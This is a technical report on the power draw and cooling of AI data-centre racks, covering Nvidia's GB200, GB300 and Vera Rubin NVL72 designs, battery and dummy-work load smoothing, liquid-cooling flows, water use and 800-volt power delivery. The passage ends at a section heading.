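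Some utilities now limit how much a site's power can vary. Southern Company allows at most 10 MW of variation at frequencies from 0.1 Hz (one cycle every ten seconds) to 5 Hz. For faster swings, up to 55 Hz, the limit drops to 2.5 MW. A 25 MW swing that switches on and off once a second has a component of about 16 MW at 1 Hz, so a cluster like Meta's would exceed the 10 MW limit without smoothing.

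The Star's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026) reports that batteries, generators and cooling systems in some data centres malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected.

### Dummy work, batteries and conversion losses

Meta's remedy is a small program that runs constantly on each GPU and keeps its arithmetic units busy with dummy calculations, which can draw nearly 800 W. The program uses only data already inside the processor, so it takes no memory from the real job. It also times its own instructions and reduces its load when they slow down, since that indicates the real job is using the same units. Meta's engineers had considered starting the dummy work only when a pause began, but that would have meant rewriting much of the training software, and their power sensors reacted too slowly to trigger it. The program slows the real job by less than 3 per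 cent and removes the pulses completely, even across a whole region.

The drawback is wasted electricity, which turns into heat. Ardestani and colleagues don't report how much is wasted, but Choukse and colleagues simulated a similar feature that Nvidia built into the GB200, which holds each GPU above a minimum power. With the minimum at 90 per cent of the rating, a training job used 10.5 per cent more energy. An overhead of that size across Meta's compute racks would be on the order of 10 MW, almost as much as the back-end network draws, and the radiators would have to remove all of it. The GB200 feature may also allow too much variation in power for the strictest utilities. Each GPU's draw can still vary between 90 and 110 per cent of its rating, so a 100 MW job could swing by 20 MW.

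Batteries smooth the load and waste much less energy. They charge while the GPUs pause and discharge when the work resumes. Choukse and colleagues favour storage in each rack, combined with dummy work on the rare occasions when a whole job starts or stops, because a battery big enough for those would sit idle the rest of the time. Jensen and colleagues, at Stanford, built a version that reacts without software. Coils and capacitors absorb changes shorter than about 50 milliseconds, and a battery handles longer ones. When the rack's power suddenly drops by 80 per cent, its draw from the grid falls gradually over 30 seconds or more. Their prototype handles 10 kW, about a fifth of a Catalina rack's power.

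Swings also waste a little power on their own account, because power supplies lose a larger share of what passes through them at very low load. In Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency*, researchers at Texas A&M University calculated the effect from manufacturers' efficiency curves, for the three conversions between a rack's 240-volt input and the 1 volt that a chip uses. Their load spends half of each second at 5,000 W and half at 510 W:

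| Power reaching the chips | Power drawn by the rack | Lost as heat |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 W | 5,534 W | 534 W |
| 510 W | 625 W | 115 W |
| Average of the two | 3,080 W | 325 W |
| Steady 2,755 W | 3,029 W | 274 W |

The chips get the same energy in the last two rows, but the converters lose 51 W more with the swinging load. Efficiency falls from 90.96 to 89.45 per cent, a relative drop of 1.66 per cent. More than half of the extra loss occurs in the low phase, when the converters keep losing power while delivering very little.

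Few real training jobs spend half their time almost idle, so the true penalty is probably smaller. Even at the full 1.7 per cent of extra electricity, Meta's compute racks would lose about 2 MW, a fraction of what dummy work might use. Conversion losses are a poor reason to fill the pauses with dummy work, and operators who do it are trying to keep their load on the grid steady. A battery in the rack can protect the grid and the converters upstream of the battery from the swings, but the final step down to 1 volt, next to the chip, is still exposed to every swing.

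## The 72-GPU rack at 120 to 140 kilowatts, with liquid supplied by the building

If a building can pipe liquid to its racks, an operator needs no radiator cabinets and can put all 72 GPUs of a pod in one rack, instead of two as Meta did. Nvidia's design for this rack comes in two versions, the GB200 NVL72 and the newer GB300 NVL72, and several server makers sell it under their own names. One rack gives off 120 to 140 kW of heat, the same as 15 to 18 ordinary 8 kW racks.

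### What the rack holds

The DGX GB200, Nvidia's own version of the rack, has 18 compute trays, nine switch trays, eight power shelves and two small switches for the management network (Nvidia, 2025). Each is 1U (4.4 cm) high, so together they fill 37 of the cabinet's 48U. A compute tray is a complete server with four GPUs and two CPUs. The compute trays hold about four times as many GPUs per unit of height as a DGX H100.

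The power shelves convert the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it to a bus bar, a metal rail up the back of the rack that every tray clips onto. At that voltage, a 135 kW load draws 2,700 amperes. The product guide from Lenovo, one of the companies that sell the GB300 rack, lists the bar's rating as only 1,400 amperes. The shelves sit at both the top and the bottom of the rack, so each end of the bar probably carries about half the current.

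### Why 72 GPUs share one cabinet

The GPUs sit close together so that copper cables can link them. Each GPU can send 7.2 terabits per second to the others over NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up network, while receiving the same amount. Its connection to the network outside the rack runs at 0.4 terabits per second in the DGX GB200 and up to 0.8 in Lenovo's GB300 rack, 9 to 18 times slower than NVLink.

The rack has 72 GPUs because each of its switch chips has 72 ports, one for each GPU. Each GPU has 18 NVLink ports, one for each of the rack's 18 switch chips (*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, 2026). Data can therefore go from any GPU to any other through a single chip, and a 73rd GPU would need a second layer of switches.

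The cables are passive, so they use no power of their own. Optical links at the same speed would need 1,296 transceivers of 800 gigabits each, with nine at each GPU and nine more per GPU at the switches. At 18 W each, they would add 23 kW to the rack.

*1,000 homes of power in a filing cabinet* (Long, 2025) attributes the demand for faster links to computing speed rising 90,000-fold over 20 years while data transfer speed rose only 30-fold, so GPUs that share a job spend more time waiting for data. (Long counts 144 GPUs in this rack, probably because each GPU package contains two chips.) In DGX H100 servers, 72 GPUs would take up three racks even at four servers per rack, and some of the cables between them would be too long for copper, which can span only a couple of metres at these speeds.

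### Which rack draws 120, 132 or 140 kW

Nvidia gives about 120 kW for the DGX GB200. Lenovo, Supermicro, HPE (Hewlett Packard Enterprise) and the Taiwanese maker GIGABYTE (*NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*), which build racks to Nvidia's design, give higher figures. Vertiv (2025), which sells power and cooling equipment, gives the highest figure for sustained power.

| Source | Rack | Power | What the figure describes |
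|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GB200 | about 120 kW | Consumption of Nvidia's own version |
| Supermicro | GB200 | 125–135 kW | Operating power |
| HPE | GB200 | 132 kW | Consumption |
| HPE | GB300 | 132 kW | Nominal thermal design power |
| Lenovo | GB300 | 135 kW | Thermal design power |
| HPE | GB300 | 132–140 kW | Range of consumption |
| GIGABYTE | GB300 | up to 140 kW | Maximum consumption |
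| Vertiv | GB300 | up to 142 kW | Most that its building design supports |

The 120 kW figure is for the GB200 and the 140 kW figure is for the GB300. The GB300 needs more power partly because its GPUs are rated at 1,400 W each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack*, compared with 1,200 W in the GB200. Nvidia publishes no power figure for the switch trays, so Thürmer and colleagues assume 1.7 kW each.

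| Part | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs | 86.4 kW | 100.8 kW |
| 36 CPUs with their memory, 300 W each | 10.8 kW | 10.8 kW |
| Nine switch trays (assumed) | 15.3 kW | 15.3 kW |
| Network cards, drives, fans, supply losses (remainder) | 7.5 kW | 8.1 kW |
| Total | 120 kW | 135 kW |

The extra 200 W per GPU adds 14.4 kW across the 72 GPUs, close to the 15 kW difference between Nvidia's 120 kW and Lenovo's 135 kW. Lenovo's guide lists the GPU at 1,100 W instead of 1,400 W, but that would leave 30 kW for the last row of the table, about four times as much as in the GB200. The 1,100 W figure is more likely the rating of the air-cooled B300.

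Sources give a figure of 132 kW for both racks, but it is less clear what that figure measures. It equals the output of four 33 kW power shelves, and Supermicro's data sheet lists it as the total for a set of eight, half of them backups. For the GB200, 132 kW is therefore probably close to the maximum draw. Data Center Dynamics reports that a building design by the equipment maker Schneider Electric also allows up to 132 kW per GB200 rack. A planner can reasonably expect a GB200 rack to draw 120 kW and size its cooling for 132 kW, and expect a GB300 rack to draw 135 kW and size its cooling for 140 kW.

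The wiring has to carry more than the sustained load. HPE and Lenovo both put the GB300's electrical peak at about 155 kW, and HPE recommends that the power rails above the racks be able to supply 192 kW. Brief spikes hardly affect the cooling, which can be sized for the sustained load. Spikes are also becoming less of a problem for the grid. When Nvidia tested the GB300's power shelves, which have built-in energy storage, during the training of a language model, peak demand on the grid fell by 30 per cent.

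Figures of 150 kW or more per rack usually include equipment outside the GPU rack. Nvidia rates a block of eight GB200 racks, with their networking and management equipment, at 1.2 MW, or 150 kW per GPU rack. Schneider Electric's *7,536 kW, Tier III, IEC, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)* (2025) describes a hall for 3,456 GPUs in 48 racks. Dividing the hall's 7,536 kW by 48 gives 157 kW per GPU rack.

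### From the cold plate to the outdoor air

In the GB300 rack, cold plates cover the GPUs, CPUs, switch chips and main network cards. If a GPU's case can run 40 °C hotter than the liquid, a 1,400 W chip needs a thermal resistance of at most 0.029 °C per watt. That is hard to achieve with air cooling, even with tall heat sinks, but a cold plate does it inside a tray 4.4 cm high.

Two vertical stainless-steel pipes, called manifolds, run along the back of the rack. One delivers cool liquid to the trays, and the other collects it after it has passed through the cold plates. Each tray connects to both pipes through quick-disconnect couplings, so a technician can pull out one tray without draining the rest.

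The manifolds lead to a coolant distribution unit, which transfers the coolant's heat to the building's water without mixing the two. Lenovo recommends deionised water as the coolant for the racks but also allows a mixture of water and glycol. HPE's unit stands in the row with the racks, can remove 1.3 MW and serves up to eight racks. Eight GB300 racks transfer about 1 MW of heat to the liquid, which leaves more than a fifth of the unit's capacity unused. Supermicro sells a 250 kW unit that fits inside a single rack. For buildings without a water supply, it sells radiator units that work much like Meta's.

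The building's loop then carries the heat outdoors. Lenovo allows water as warm as 45 °C to enter the rack, so dry coolers are enough for most of the year in most climates. Schneider Electric's GB300 hall still includes chillers for hot days and for air-cooled equipment, but they produce warmer water than the usual 6 to 10 °C.

### How much liquid, and how much air instead

If water absorbed all the heat from a 140 kW rack and warmed by 10 °C, it would have to flow at 140,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10), or 3.3 kg per second. That is 200 litres per minute, about as much as a bathtub holds. Removing the same heat with air that also warmed by 10 °C would take 11.6 cubic metres of air per second. The rack's front opening is about one square metre, so the air would enter at nearly 12 metres per second (42 km/h). It would have to move much faster inside the trays, where chips and circuit boards block most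 of its path.

In practice the flow depends on how warm the water is when it arrives. Lenovo lists the flow that a GB300 rack needs at five supply temperatures. The last two columns of this table follow from the heat that the liquid takes up, which is 90 per cent of 135 kW:

| Water enters at | Flow needed | Water warms by | Water leaves at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 59 litres per minute | 30 °C | 55 °C |
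| 30 °C | 71 | 25 °C | 55 °C |
| 35 °C | 89 | 20 °C | 55 °C |
| 40 °C | 119 | 15 °C | 55 °C |
| 45 °C | 177 | 10 °C | 55 °C |

The water leaves at about 55 °C at every supply temperature. That appears to be the limit the designers worked to, so warmer supply water has to flow faster to stay below it.

Pumping the liquid faster takes little extra power. The pressure needed to push it through the rack rises from 2.3 pounds per square inch in the first row to 18.4 in the last. Multiplying pressure by flow gives the power that goes into the liquid, about 16 W at 25 °C and 370 W at 45 °C. Real pumps draw perhaps twice that, and the rest of the piping adds more. Even so, the total is tiny compared with the power used by fans in a dense air-cooled server, which is roughly 15 per cent of the server's power and would be 20 kW in a rack of this power. Using 45 °C water instead of 25 °C water therefore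 adds a few hundred watts of pumping per rack and can save an operator from running a chiller for most of the year.

### The heat that air still has to remove

Transceivers, drives, the power distribution boards in each tray, and the power shelves have no cold plates. Makers estimate that these parts produce 10 to 15 per cent of the rack's heat. HPE's GB200 rack releases 17 of its 132 kW into the air. Lenovo's product guide lists about 10 per cent, or 13.5 kW, for the GB300, but its interactive tour of the same rack lists 18 kW. The higher figure is safer for planning because it is stated in kilowatts and is close to HPE's.

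That leftover heat, 18 kW, is more than most whole racks produce. It is over twice the load of the 8 kW conventional rack, and at 83 per cent of the sites in the Uptime Institute's survey the most common rack density is below 15 kW. Removing it takes 1.35 cubic metres of air per second if the air warms by 11 °C. A hall of these racks therefore needs the air handling of a fairly dense conventional hall as well as the liquid loop. HPE sells a water-cooled rear door for this rack that can reduce the load on the room.

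Lenovo lists the power shelves' efficiency at roughly 97 per cent, so they lose about 4 kW as heat when converting 135 kW.

Every GB300 compute tray still has eight small fans, or 144 in a full rack, and Lenovo estimates the noise behind a working rack at about 92 decibels. NIOSH halves the permitted exposure time for every 3 decibels above 85, which leaves a technician about an hour and a half a day there without hearing protection. The newer Vera Rubin racks have no fans, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026).

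### What the cooling parts cost

Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that the liquid-cooling parts in one GB300 rack are worth $49,860. Each of the 18 compute trays accounts for $2,260 and each of the nine switch trays for $1,020. Most of the total is for cold plates, which are $300 each for the GPUs and CPUs and $200 each for the switch chips. A compute tray has six $300 plates, which leaves $460 for its other cooling parts.

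The total is about $690 per GPU, or $410 per kilowatt of heat the liquid removes. It is an analyst's estimate of the components' value, and an operator buying a finished rack may pay more for them.

The estimate also covers only what is inside the trays, since the two kinds of tray add up to exactly $49,860. It leaves out the manifolds, the coolant distribution unit, the pipes to the racks, the outdoor dry coolers or chillers, and the air handlers needed for the remaining 10 to 15 per cent of the heat. For a data-centre operator comparing liquid with air, $50,000 is therefore the minimum cost.

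Morgan Stanley expects the figure to reach $55,710 for the Vera Rubin rack. The two totals differ by 12 per cent, although Tom's Hardware reports a 17 per cent rise.

### Leaks, weight and other practical troubles

At 45 °C, about three litres of coolant flow through the rack every second, and a burst main hose could spill it at the same rate. Lenovo's version of the rack has a tray underneath to catch leaks and supports sensors that report them. Nvidia lists equipment damage, downtime and lost data among the reasons for detecting leaks early.

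Stopping the coolant is only part of the response to a leak, because the chips keep producing heat. If the flow stopped in a rack holding 50 litres of water, 121 kW would warm that water by about 0.6 °C every second, and the computers would have to shut down within a minute or so. Nvidia (2026) likewise describes management software meant to handle computing, power and cooling together when a leak occurs. These precautions are evidence of how much damage a leak could do, but not of how often leaks happen.

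If a coolant distribution unit shared by eight racks fails, 576 GPUs lose their cooling at once. Supermicro's in-rack unit has two pumps that technicians can replace while the unit runs, which guards against a pump breakdown, the most obvious failure.

According to HPE, a loaded GB300 rack weighs 3,300 pounds (1.5 tonnes) on a footprint of 60 by 107 cm, or 2.3 tonnes per square metre. Four DGX H100 servers weigh 520 kg, and an empty cabinet like Lenovo's adds 185 kg, so the new rack weighs about twice as much as a full rack of the old servers. HPE's version is also 2.5 metres tall, which can make it hard to move through doors and into lifts.

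When Nvidia showed the GB200 rack in 2024, TechRadar reported that many data centres could supply at most 60 kW to a rack and suggested that a half-filled version might follow. A GB300 rack with all eight power shelves needs eight separate heavy power cables.

Repairs require replacing larger parts than in an ordinary server. Lenovo solders the CPU to the same board as the GPUs, so a faulty CPU means replacing the whole module. The company recommends keeping spare trays on site, at least 2 per cent of the number in use. For a cluster of 16 racks with 288 compute trays, that is six spares.

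Lenovo ships the rack dry, with pressurised nitrogen in its pipes, and it can withstand −40 °C in that state. Once filled with deionised water, it must stay above 5 °C even when switched off.

### Racks from Google, Amazon and AMD

Other companies build racks around their own accelerators, and the chip's power rating gives a rough idea of the rack's power. Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki list 157 W for the seventh generation of Google's TPU, which is almost certainly too low, since the same table lists 900 W for Intel's Gaudi 3, which has only two-thirds as much memory. Using the 157 W figure would greatly underestimate the heat from Google's racks. Google's Brazos cooling units are designed for 60 kW racks, which is a better indication of the power of some of its machines, although those racks need not hold TPUs.

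The survey does not list Amazon's Trainium, so it offers no basis for a similar estimate of a Trainium rack.

AMD's Helios rack, like Nvidia's, holds 72 accelerators. Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki give 1,600 W for the MI400X, the chip generation Helios uses, so the accelerators alone would draw 115 kW. In the GB300 rack, everything other than the GPUs takes about 34 kW. If the rest of a Helios rack needs as much, the total is about 150 kW, slightly more than any of the sustained figures for the GB300. This estimate uses a chip rating and Nvidia's overhead, and AMD's switches and network cards could easily change the total by 10 kW in either direction.

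## Racks of 190 kilowatts and more, cooled entirely by warm liquid

Nvidia's successor to the GB300 rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, went into full production in 2026. It still holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, but it gives off 187 to 227 kW of heat, as much as 23 to 28 ordinary 8 kW racks. Liquid carries away nearly all of that heat and can enter the rack at 45 °C, so in much of the world outdoor air can cool the liquid without refrigeration.

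### Why sources give 187, 227 and 246 kW

Most of the spread comes from two power settings for the same hardware. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, report that Nvidia lets each GPU run with a limit of 2,300 W for the highest speed (MaxP) or 1,800 W for the most computing per watt (MaxQ). They estimate that MaxP raises the rack's power by about 20 per cent and its speed by much less.

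Nvidia gives 227 kW as the rack's thermal design power at MaxP. The 187 kW figure for MaxQ comes from a weaker source, Manish AI's blog post *Why Vera Rubin Changes Everything About Cooling*, but it fits the other numbers. The 72 GPUs each draw 500 W less at MaxQ, which accounts for 36 kW of the 40 kW difference. Lower losses in the power converters would account for roughly the other 4 kW, since Joshi and colleagues put the efficiency of the whole chain from the rack's input to the chip at about 91 per cent.

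| Part | GB300 | Vera Rubin, MaxQ | Vera Rubin, MaxP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs | 100.8 kW | 129.6 kW | 165.6 kW |
| 36 CPUs | 10.8 kW | 7.2 kW | 7.2 kW |
| Switch chips, network cards, drives, losses (remainder) | 23.4 kW | 50.2 kW | 54.2 kW |
| Total | 135 kW | 187 kW | 227 kW |

The CPU row uses the 200 W that Chu and colleagues say is left for each CPU when its two GPUs run at full power. The remainder has more than doubled, partly because the rack now has 36 NVLink switch chips instead of 18 and twice as many network cards per GPU.

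Spheron, a cloud company, traces two other common figures, 190 and 230 kW, to a single analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. They are rounded versions of the same two settings. A figure of 166 kW, which also circulated for a while, covers only the 72 GPUs, at 2.3 kW each.

Schneider Electric's *Data center power density* lists Vera Rubin at up to 246 kW without giving a basis for the figure, which probably belongs to AMD's Helios instead. Capacity's *Schneider Electric and AMD unveil reference design for 246kW AI racks* (2026) reports that Schneider's design for Helios, published in July, supports racks of up to 246 kW. That is far more than the 150 kW estimated earlier from a 1,600 W chip rating, so either AMD's finished chips draw much more than 1,600 W or the design leaves a lot of headroom. According to ABI Research (2026), Helios is a double-width rack due for mass production in the second quarter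 of 2027. At 246 kW, it would draw 123 kW per standard rack width, less than a GB300 rack.

Larger power figures include equipment outside the rack. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes cooling for 227 kW per rack but allots 5 MW to every 16 racks, or 312 kW each, because that total also covers networking, storage and cooling.

Nvidia advises operators to size the wiring and cooling at the racks for MaxP, but the building's water loop for MaxQ. For 100 racks, that means 22.7 MW of cooling capacity at the racks and 18.7 MW in the water loop. The plan works if software keeps the racks from all running at MaxP at once, much as Meta's Dimmer does. Nvidia's product page goes further and lists 40,000 GPUs for a 100 MW site, or 180 kW per rack. That is below even MaxQ, so it depends on many racks running under their limits at any moment.

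### Liquid on every component

Air removes 10 to 15 per cent of the heat from GB200 and GB300 racks. In a Vera Rubin compute tray, every module has a cold plate, including the network cards, drives and transceiver sockets at the front. A single plate covers each main board, with its two GPUs, CPU, memory and voltage regulators. Coolant enters at the back of the tray, and a small manifold in the middle distributes it to the modules.

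The GPUs are the hardest part to cool. If the chip's case can run 40 °C hotter than the liquid, removing 2,300 W requires a thermal resistance of at most 0.017 °C per watt, compared with 0.029 for the GB300. Chu and colleagues report that the channels inside the new cold plate are 100 micrometres apart instead of 150, which puts more metal surface in contact with the liquid. A layer of liquid metal carries heat from the chip's lid to the plate, and gold plating protects the copper from corrosion.

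Without fans, trays no longer need perforated fronts, and systems can be smaller. Parker gives the example of one that took up six rack units and now fits in two.

The power conductors need liquid cooling as well. At 50 V, a 227 kW rack draws about 4,500 A through its bus bar, compared with 2,700 A for a GB300 rack. The heat in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so the GB300's bar would produce 2.8 times as much heat at 4,500 A, with no moving air to remove it. Nvidia's new bar can carry more than 5,000 A, and coolant runs along it.

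Parker writes that the system has no fans, but this probably leaves out the power shelves. Miller (2026), in *Liquid Cooling is Coming to the Power Shelf*, reported from a conference in October that Nvidia and its suppliers were still developing fanless shelves, and that today's power supplies use fans and heat sinks. Supplying 227 kW wastes about 7 kW at the 97 per cent efficiency Lenovo lists for the GB300's shelves, or about 14 kW at the 94 per cent Manish AI assumes. Until liquid-cooled shelves arrive, a planner should allow each Vera Rubin rack about as much room air as one or two ordinary racks need.

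That is still much less than Helios may need. Schneider's design removes up to 84 per cent of the heat with liquid. If that share applies to a single 246 kW rack, air must remove the remaining 39 kW.

### How much liquid a 227 kW rack needs

If water warms by 10 °C in the rack, removing 227 kW takes 5.4 kg of water per second (227,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10)). That is 325 litres per minute, which needs a pipe 6 cm across at a flow speed of two metres per second. According to Parker, the coolant is three parts water to one part propylene glycol, which holds slightly less heat than pure water, so the real flow is about 5 per cent higher. Removing the same heat with air that warms by 11 °C would take 17 cubic metres of air per second.

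The 10 °C rise matches Parker's figures of 45 °C at the inlet and roughly 55 °C at the outlet. Chu and colleagues believe the rack will tolerate coolant leaving at up to 65 °C, in which case the flow could fall to about 163 litres per minute. They expect flows 2 to 2.5 times those of Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, and think couplings two inches (5 cm) across will be enough.

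The coolant distribution units also need more capacity. Operators now connect about ten GB200 racks to each unit and would like to keep that ratio, but ten Vera Rubin racks give off up to 2.3 MW, more than the largest in-row units can handle. HPE's 1.3 MW unit, which serves eight GB300 racks, could serve five Vera Rubin racks.

### Cooling without chillers

The highest outdoor temperature at which a site can run without chillers depends on the heat exchangers between the coolant and the air. Manish AI allows 5 to 8 °C between the water leaving a dry cooler and the air around it, and concludes that outdoor air is sufficient up to about 40 °C. That calculation leaves out the heat exchanger in the coolant distribution unit. Chu and colleagues describe a Schneider design for the GB300 in which the building's water has to be about 3 °C cooler than the coolant leaving that unit. Coolant at 45 °C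 therefore requires building water at about 42 °C and, with the same 5 to 8 °C allowance at the dry cooler, outdoor air below 34 to 37 °C.

In Dublin, a site could do without chillers all year. Manish AI gives the hot-weather design temperature there as 23 °C, which leaves at least 11 °C to spare. For Phoenix, Arizona, the equivalent is 43 °C, and Manish AI estimates that a site could do without chillers for about 95 per cent of the year. With the lower limit of 34 to 37 °C, the share must be smaller, because Phoenix passes 35 °C on most summer afternoons.

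Nvidia's planning guide is more cautious than the blog about both places. It suggests that an Irish site may need some extra cooling in the hottest part of the year, and that an Arizona site may need it for much of the year, plus chillers in the worst heat. The Irish case makes sense if the operator saves money by installing fewer dry coolers, which then need a bigger temperature difference between the water and the air. With a 16 °C difference, the outdoor temperature limit drops to 26 °C, which Ireland reaches on its hottest days. Parker quotes an Nvidia director as saying chillers may be necessary for "maybe 1% of the year" in some climates, or about 88 hours. That is plausible for a mild climate but too low for Arizona.

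Even a chiller that runs for only 88 hours needs power capacity. Manish AI assumes that chillers draw 0.3 to 0.5 kW for each kilowatt of heat they remove. At the lower figure, a 227 kW rack could need up to 68 kW of chiller power on the hottest afternoon. The operator has to either reserve that power all year or slow the GPUs in hot weather. Switching the rack to MaxQ would cut its heat by 40 kW. Siemens has published a Vera Rubin design with 136 MW of facility capacity for 100 MW of computing, and part of the difference is presumably for cooling on hot days.

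#### Warm water is older than Vera Rubin

In 2012, IBM announced a supercomputer that could be cooled with water at up to 45 °C, and its waste heat warmed the buildings of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in winter. Lenovo allows the same water temperature for the GB300. Vera Rubin differs from the GB300 in how much heat it leaves in the room. A GB300 rack can release 18 kW into the air, and removing that heat requires a second, cooler loop, however warm the main loop is.

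Nvidia's design still has a second loop for air-cooled support equipment, but that loop carries a much smaller share of the heat.

Most operators do not yet use water as warm as their equipment allows. According to Chu and colleagues, most Blackwell sites are designed for water at 20 to 30 °C, and only a few operators, such as Firmus, have removed their chillers. Others keep chillers as a backup, or so that the same hall can house different equipment.

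Cooler water also leaves more time to respond when a pump fails. If a rack's loop holds 50 litres, 227 kW warms it by about 1.1 °C per second. Coolant takes about 37 seconds to reach 65 °C if it starts at 25 °C, but about 18 seconds if it starts at 45 °C.

Chu and colleagues estimate that air-cooled chillers cost roughly $0.5 million per megawatt, while dry coolers, or towers that evaporate a little water in hot weather, cost $0.2 million. Leaving out chillers therefore saves about $68,000 for one 227 kW rack.

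### Nvidia's claim of near-zero water use

Nvidia claims that its design can cut a site's cooling water from about 2.6 million US gallons per megawatt per year to almost nothing. The starting figure is reasonable. A one-megawatt load gives off 31.5 trillion joules of heat in a year, and evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules, so removing all the heat by evaporation would take about 13 million litres, or 3.5 million gallons. Nvidia's baseline is about three quarters of this, as expected for a cooling tower that also sheds some heat by warming the air.

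The other half of the claim depends on the building and its climate. A dry-cooled site in Ireland could come close to zero. But the rack doesn't require dry cooling, and Supermicro's blueprint for the same rack includes 1 MW cooling towers.

A hot site that shed all its heat by evaporation for 5 per cent of the hours in a year would use about 170,000 gallons per megawatt, one-fifteenth of Nvidia's baseline. At 20 per cent of the hours it would use about 700,000, more than a quarter of the baseline. An operator in Arizona can avoid this by running chillers that use no water, though these use more electricity. "Near zero" is therefore a fair description of a dry-cooled site in a mild climate, but optimistic elsewhere. It also excludes the water that power stations use to generate the site's electricity.

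### Why power delivery is the next limit

As racks draw more, getting electricity in becomes as hard as getting heat out. At a fixed voltage, current rises in proportion to power:

| Rack power | Current at 50 V | Current at 800 V | Water, warming by 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 kW (GB300) | 2,700 A | 169 A | 193 litres per minute |
| 227 kW (Vera Rubin) | 4,540 A | 284 A | 325 |
| 600 kW | 12,000 A | 750 A | 860 |
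| 1,000 kW | 20,000 A | 1,250 A | 1,430 |

The last column is calculated as if liquid removed all the heat. A 1 MW rack needs a pipe about 12 cm across, which is awkward but possible.

The amount of copper needed is the bigger problem. A copper bar with a cross-section of 10 square centimetres gives off about 500 W of heat per metre when it carries 5,000 A. At 12,000 A, the bar must be 58 square centimetres to give off the same heat, and it weighs about 52 kg per metre. The circuit also needs a second bar for the return current. At 20,000 A, each bar would need 160 square centimetres and weigh about 140 kg per metre. For the same power, raising the voltage from 50 to 800 V cuts the current to 1/16 and the heat in a given conductor to 1/256.

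The main boards in Vera Rubin already use this principle on a small scale. Each one draws 4,800 W, which is 96 A at 50 V or 400 A at 12 V. Earlier boards received 12 V from a converter at the front of the tray. The new ones take 50 V directly and convert it next to the chips, which cuts the power lost on the way to them by a factor of 17.

Power supplies also take up space. Chu and colleagues describe shelves for Vera Rubin that are 3U high and supply 110 kW each. The rack's 227 kW is slightly more than two shelves can supply, so it needs three, plus a spare. A 600 kW rack would need six plus a spare, or 21U of the cabinet. A 1 MW rack would need ten plus a spare, or 33U, which would leave little room for computers.

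#### Separate power cabinets and 800 volts

One solution is to move the conversion into a separate cabinet next to the rack, often called a sidecar. It turns the building's alternating current into direct current at 800 V, which thin cables carry to the rack. The consulting firm McKinsey reports that some experts see sidecars as temporary and others as lasting. The next step would be to distribute 800 V throughout the building. Solid-state transformers, which use semiconductor switches in place of most of a conventional transformer's copper and iron, would convert the grid's supply at the edge of the site.

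That would remove some of the conversion steps. McKinsey estimates that each step loses 1 to 3 per cent of the power as heat. Three steps losing 2 per cent each would waste about 35 kW of the power going to a 600 kW rack, as much heat as four ordinary racks give off.

It would also save copper in the building. A 500 kW rack on a conventional supply needs about 700 A in each of three conductors, according to McKinsey, but at 800 V it needs 625 A in each of two. The total current falls by about 40 per cent, the lower end of the 40 to 50 per cent copper saving that McKinsey projects for a fully converted site.

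Vera Rubin can't take full advantage of this. Its trays accept only 50 V, so a rack fed from an 800 V cabinet still needs internal shelves to step the voltage down. Schneider's design for the rack, unveiled in March 2026, uses an ordinary 480 V AC supply, according to Data Centre Review's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and AVEVA unveil AI data centre design tools* (2026).

Safety is a major obstacle to 800 V. A technician can work near a 50 V bar with modest precautions, but 800 V can kill. Direct current is also harder to interrupt, because alternating current drops to zero many times a second, which helps a breaker put out the arc. McKinsey says that standards for testing and installing direct-current equipment are less mature than those for alternating current, and that electricians will need new training. It expects most operators to mix the two systems in the near term.

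#### Liquid-cooled power shelves

At the Open Compute Project's summit in October 2026, Nvidia and the power-supply maker Megmeet presented a 110 kW power shelf with no fans. Miller reports that it is 2U high, compared with 3U for the shelves Chu and colleagues describe, and that a cold plate under the electronics removes the heat. Seven of these shelves, enough for a 600 kW rack, would take up 14U instead of 21U. Delta and Flex showed similar products.

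An Nvidia engineer told the summit that air cooling for power supplies will not keep up as racks reach 750 kW to 1 MW. Sealing the supply also keeps out dust, a common cause of short circuits, and running it cooler makes it last longer. He said the life of its electrolytic capacitors doubles with every 10 °C reduction in temperature. Megmeet, which has a commercial interest because it sells power shelves, cites its own study in which liquid cooling for both computers and power supplies cut construction costs by up to 10 per cent.

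Cooling the power cabinets with liquid requires more plumbing and risks leaks close to high-voltage parts. Megmeet fits sensors that cut the power when they detect liquid. The building needs to pipe coolant to the power cabinets as well as the computers, which older sites were not built to do.

### Racks of 600 kilowatts, and talk of a megawatt

Nvidia's Kyber is the largest rack with a name and a published power figure. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks*, which follows Nvidia's 2025 roadmap, lists its power as up to 600 kW and its planned date as 2027. Kyber is meant to take 800 V directly and hold 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs. Nvidia almost certainly reached that number by counting the separate pieces of silicon inside each GPU package, as it did in 2025 when it called the present 72-GPU rack the NVL144. It went back to counting packages in December 2025, so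 Kyber's name may change too.

The 600 kW figure could also change. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reports that the Rubin GPU's power rating rose from 1.8 to 2.3 kW shortly before launch, which increased the rack's power by 36 kW, or about a fifth.

Racks of 1 MW are forecast but are not yet products. McKinsey expects them later this decade if the present trend continues, while Chu and colleagues say large cloud companies are planning for them within a couple of years. A 1 MW rack would give off as much heat as 125 ordinary racks. Pipes, pumps and power cabinets would fill most of a hall built around such racks, and the computers would take up a small part of the floor.

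## The same ten megawatts filled with different racks

A building with 10 MW of computing load gives off 10 MW of heat, whether it holds 1,280 ordinary racks or 44 of Nvidia's newest. But the type of rack affects the floor space, the ducts and pipes, the electricity used for cooling, and how long the operator has to react when a pump fails.

### Floor, air and pipes

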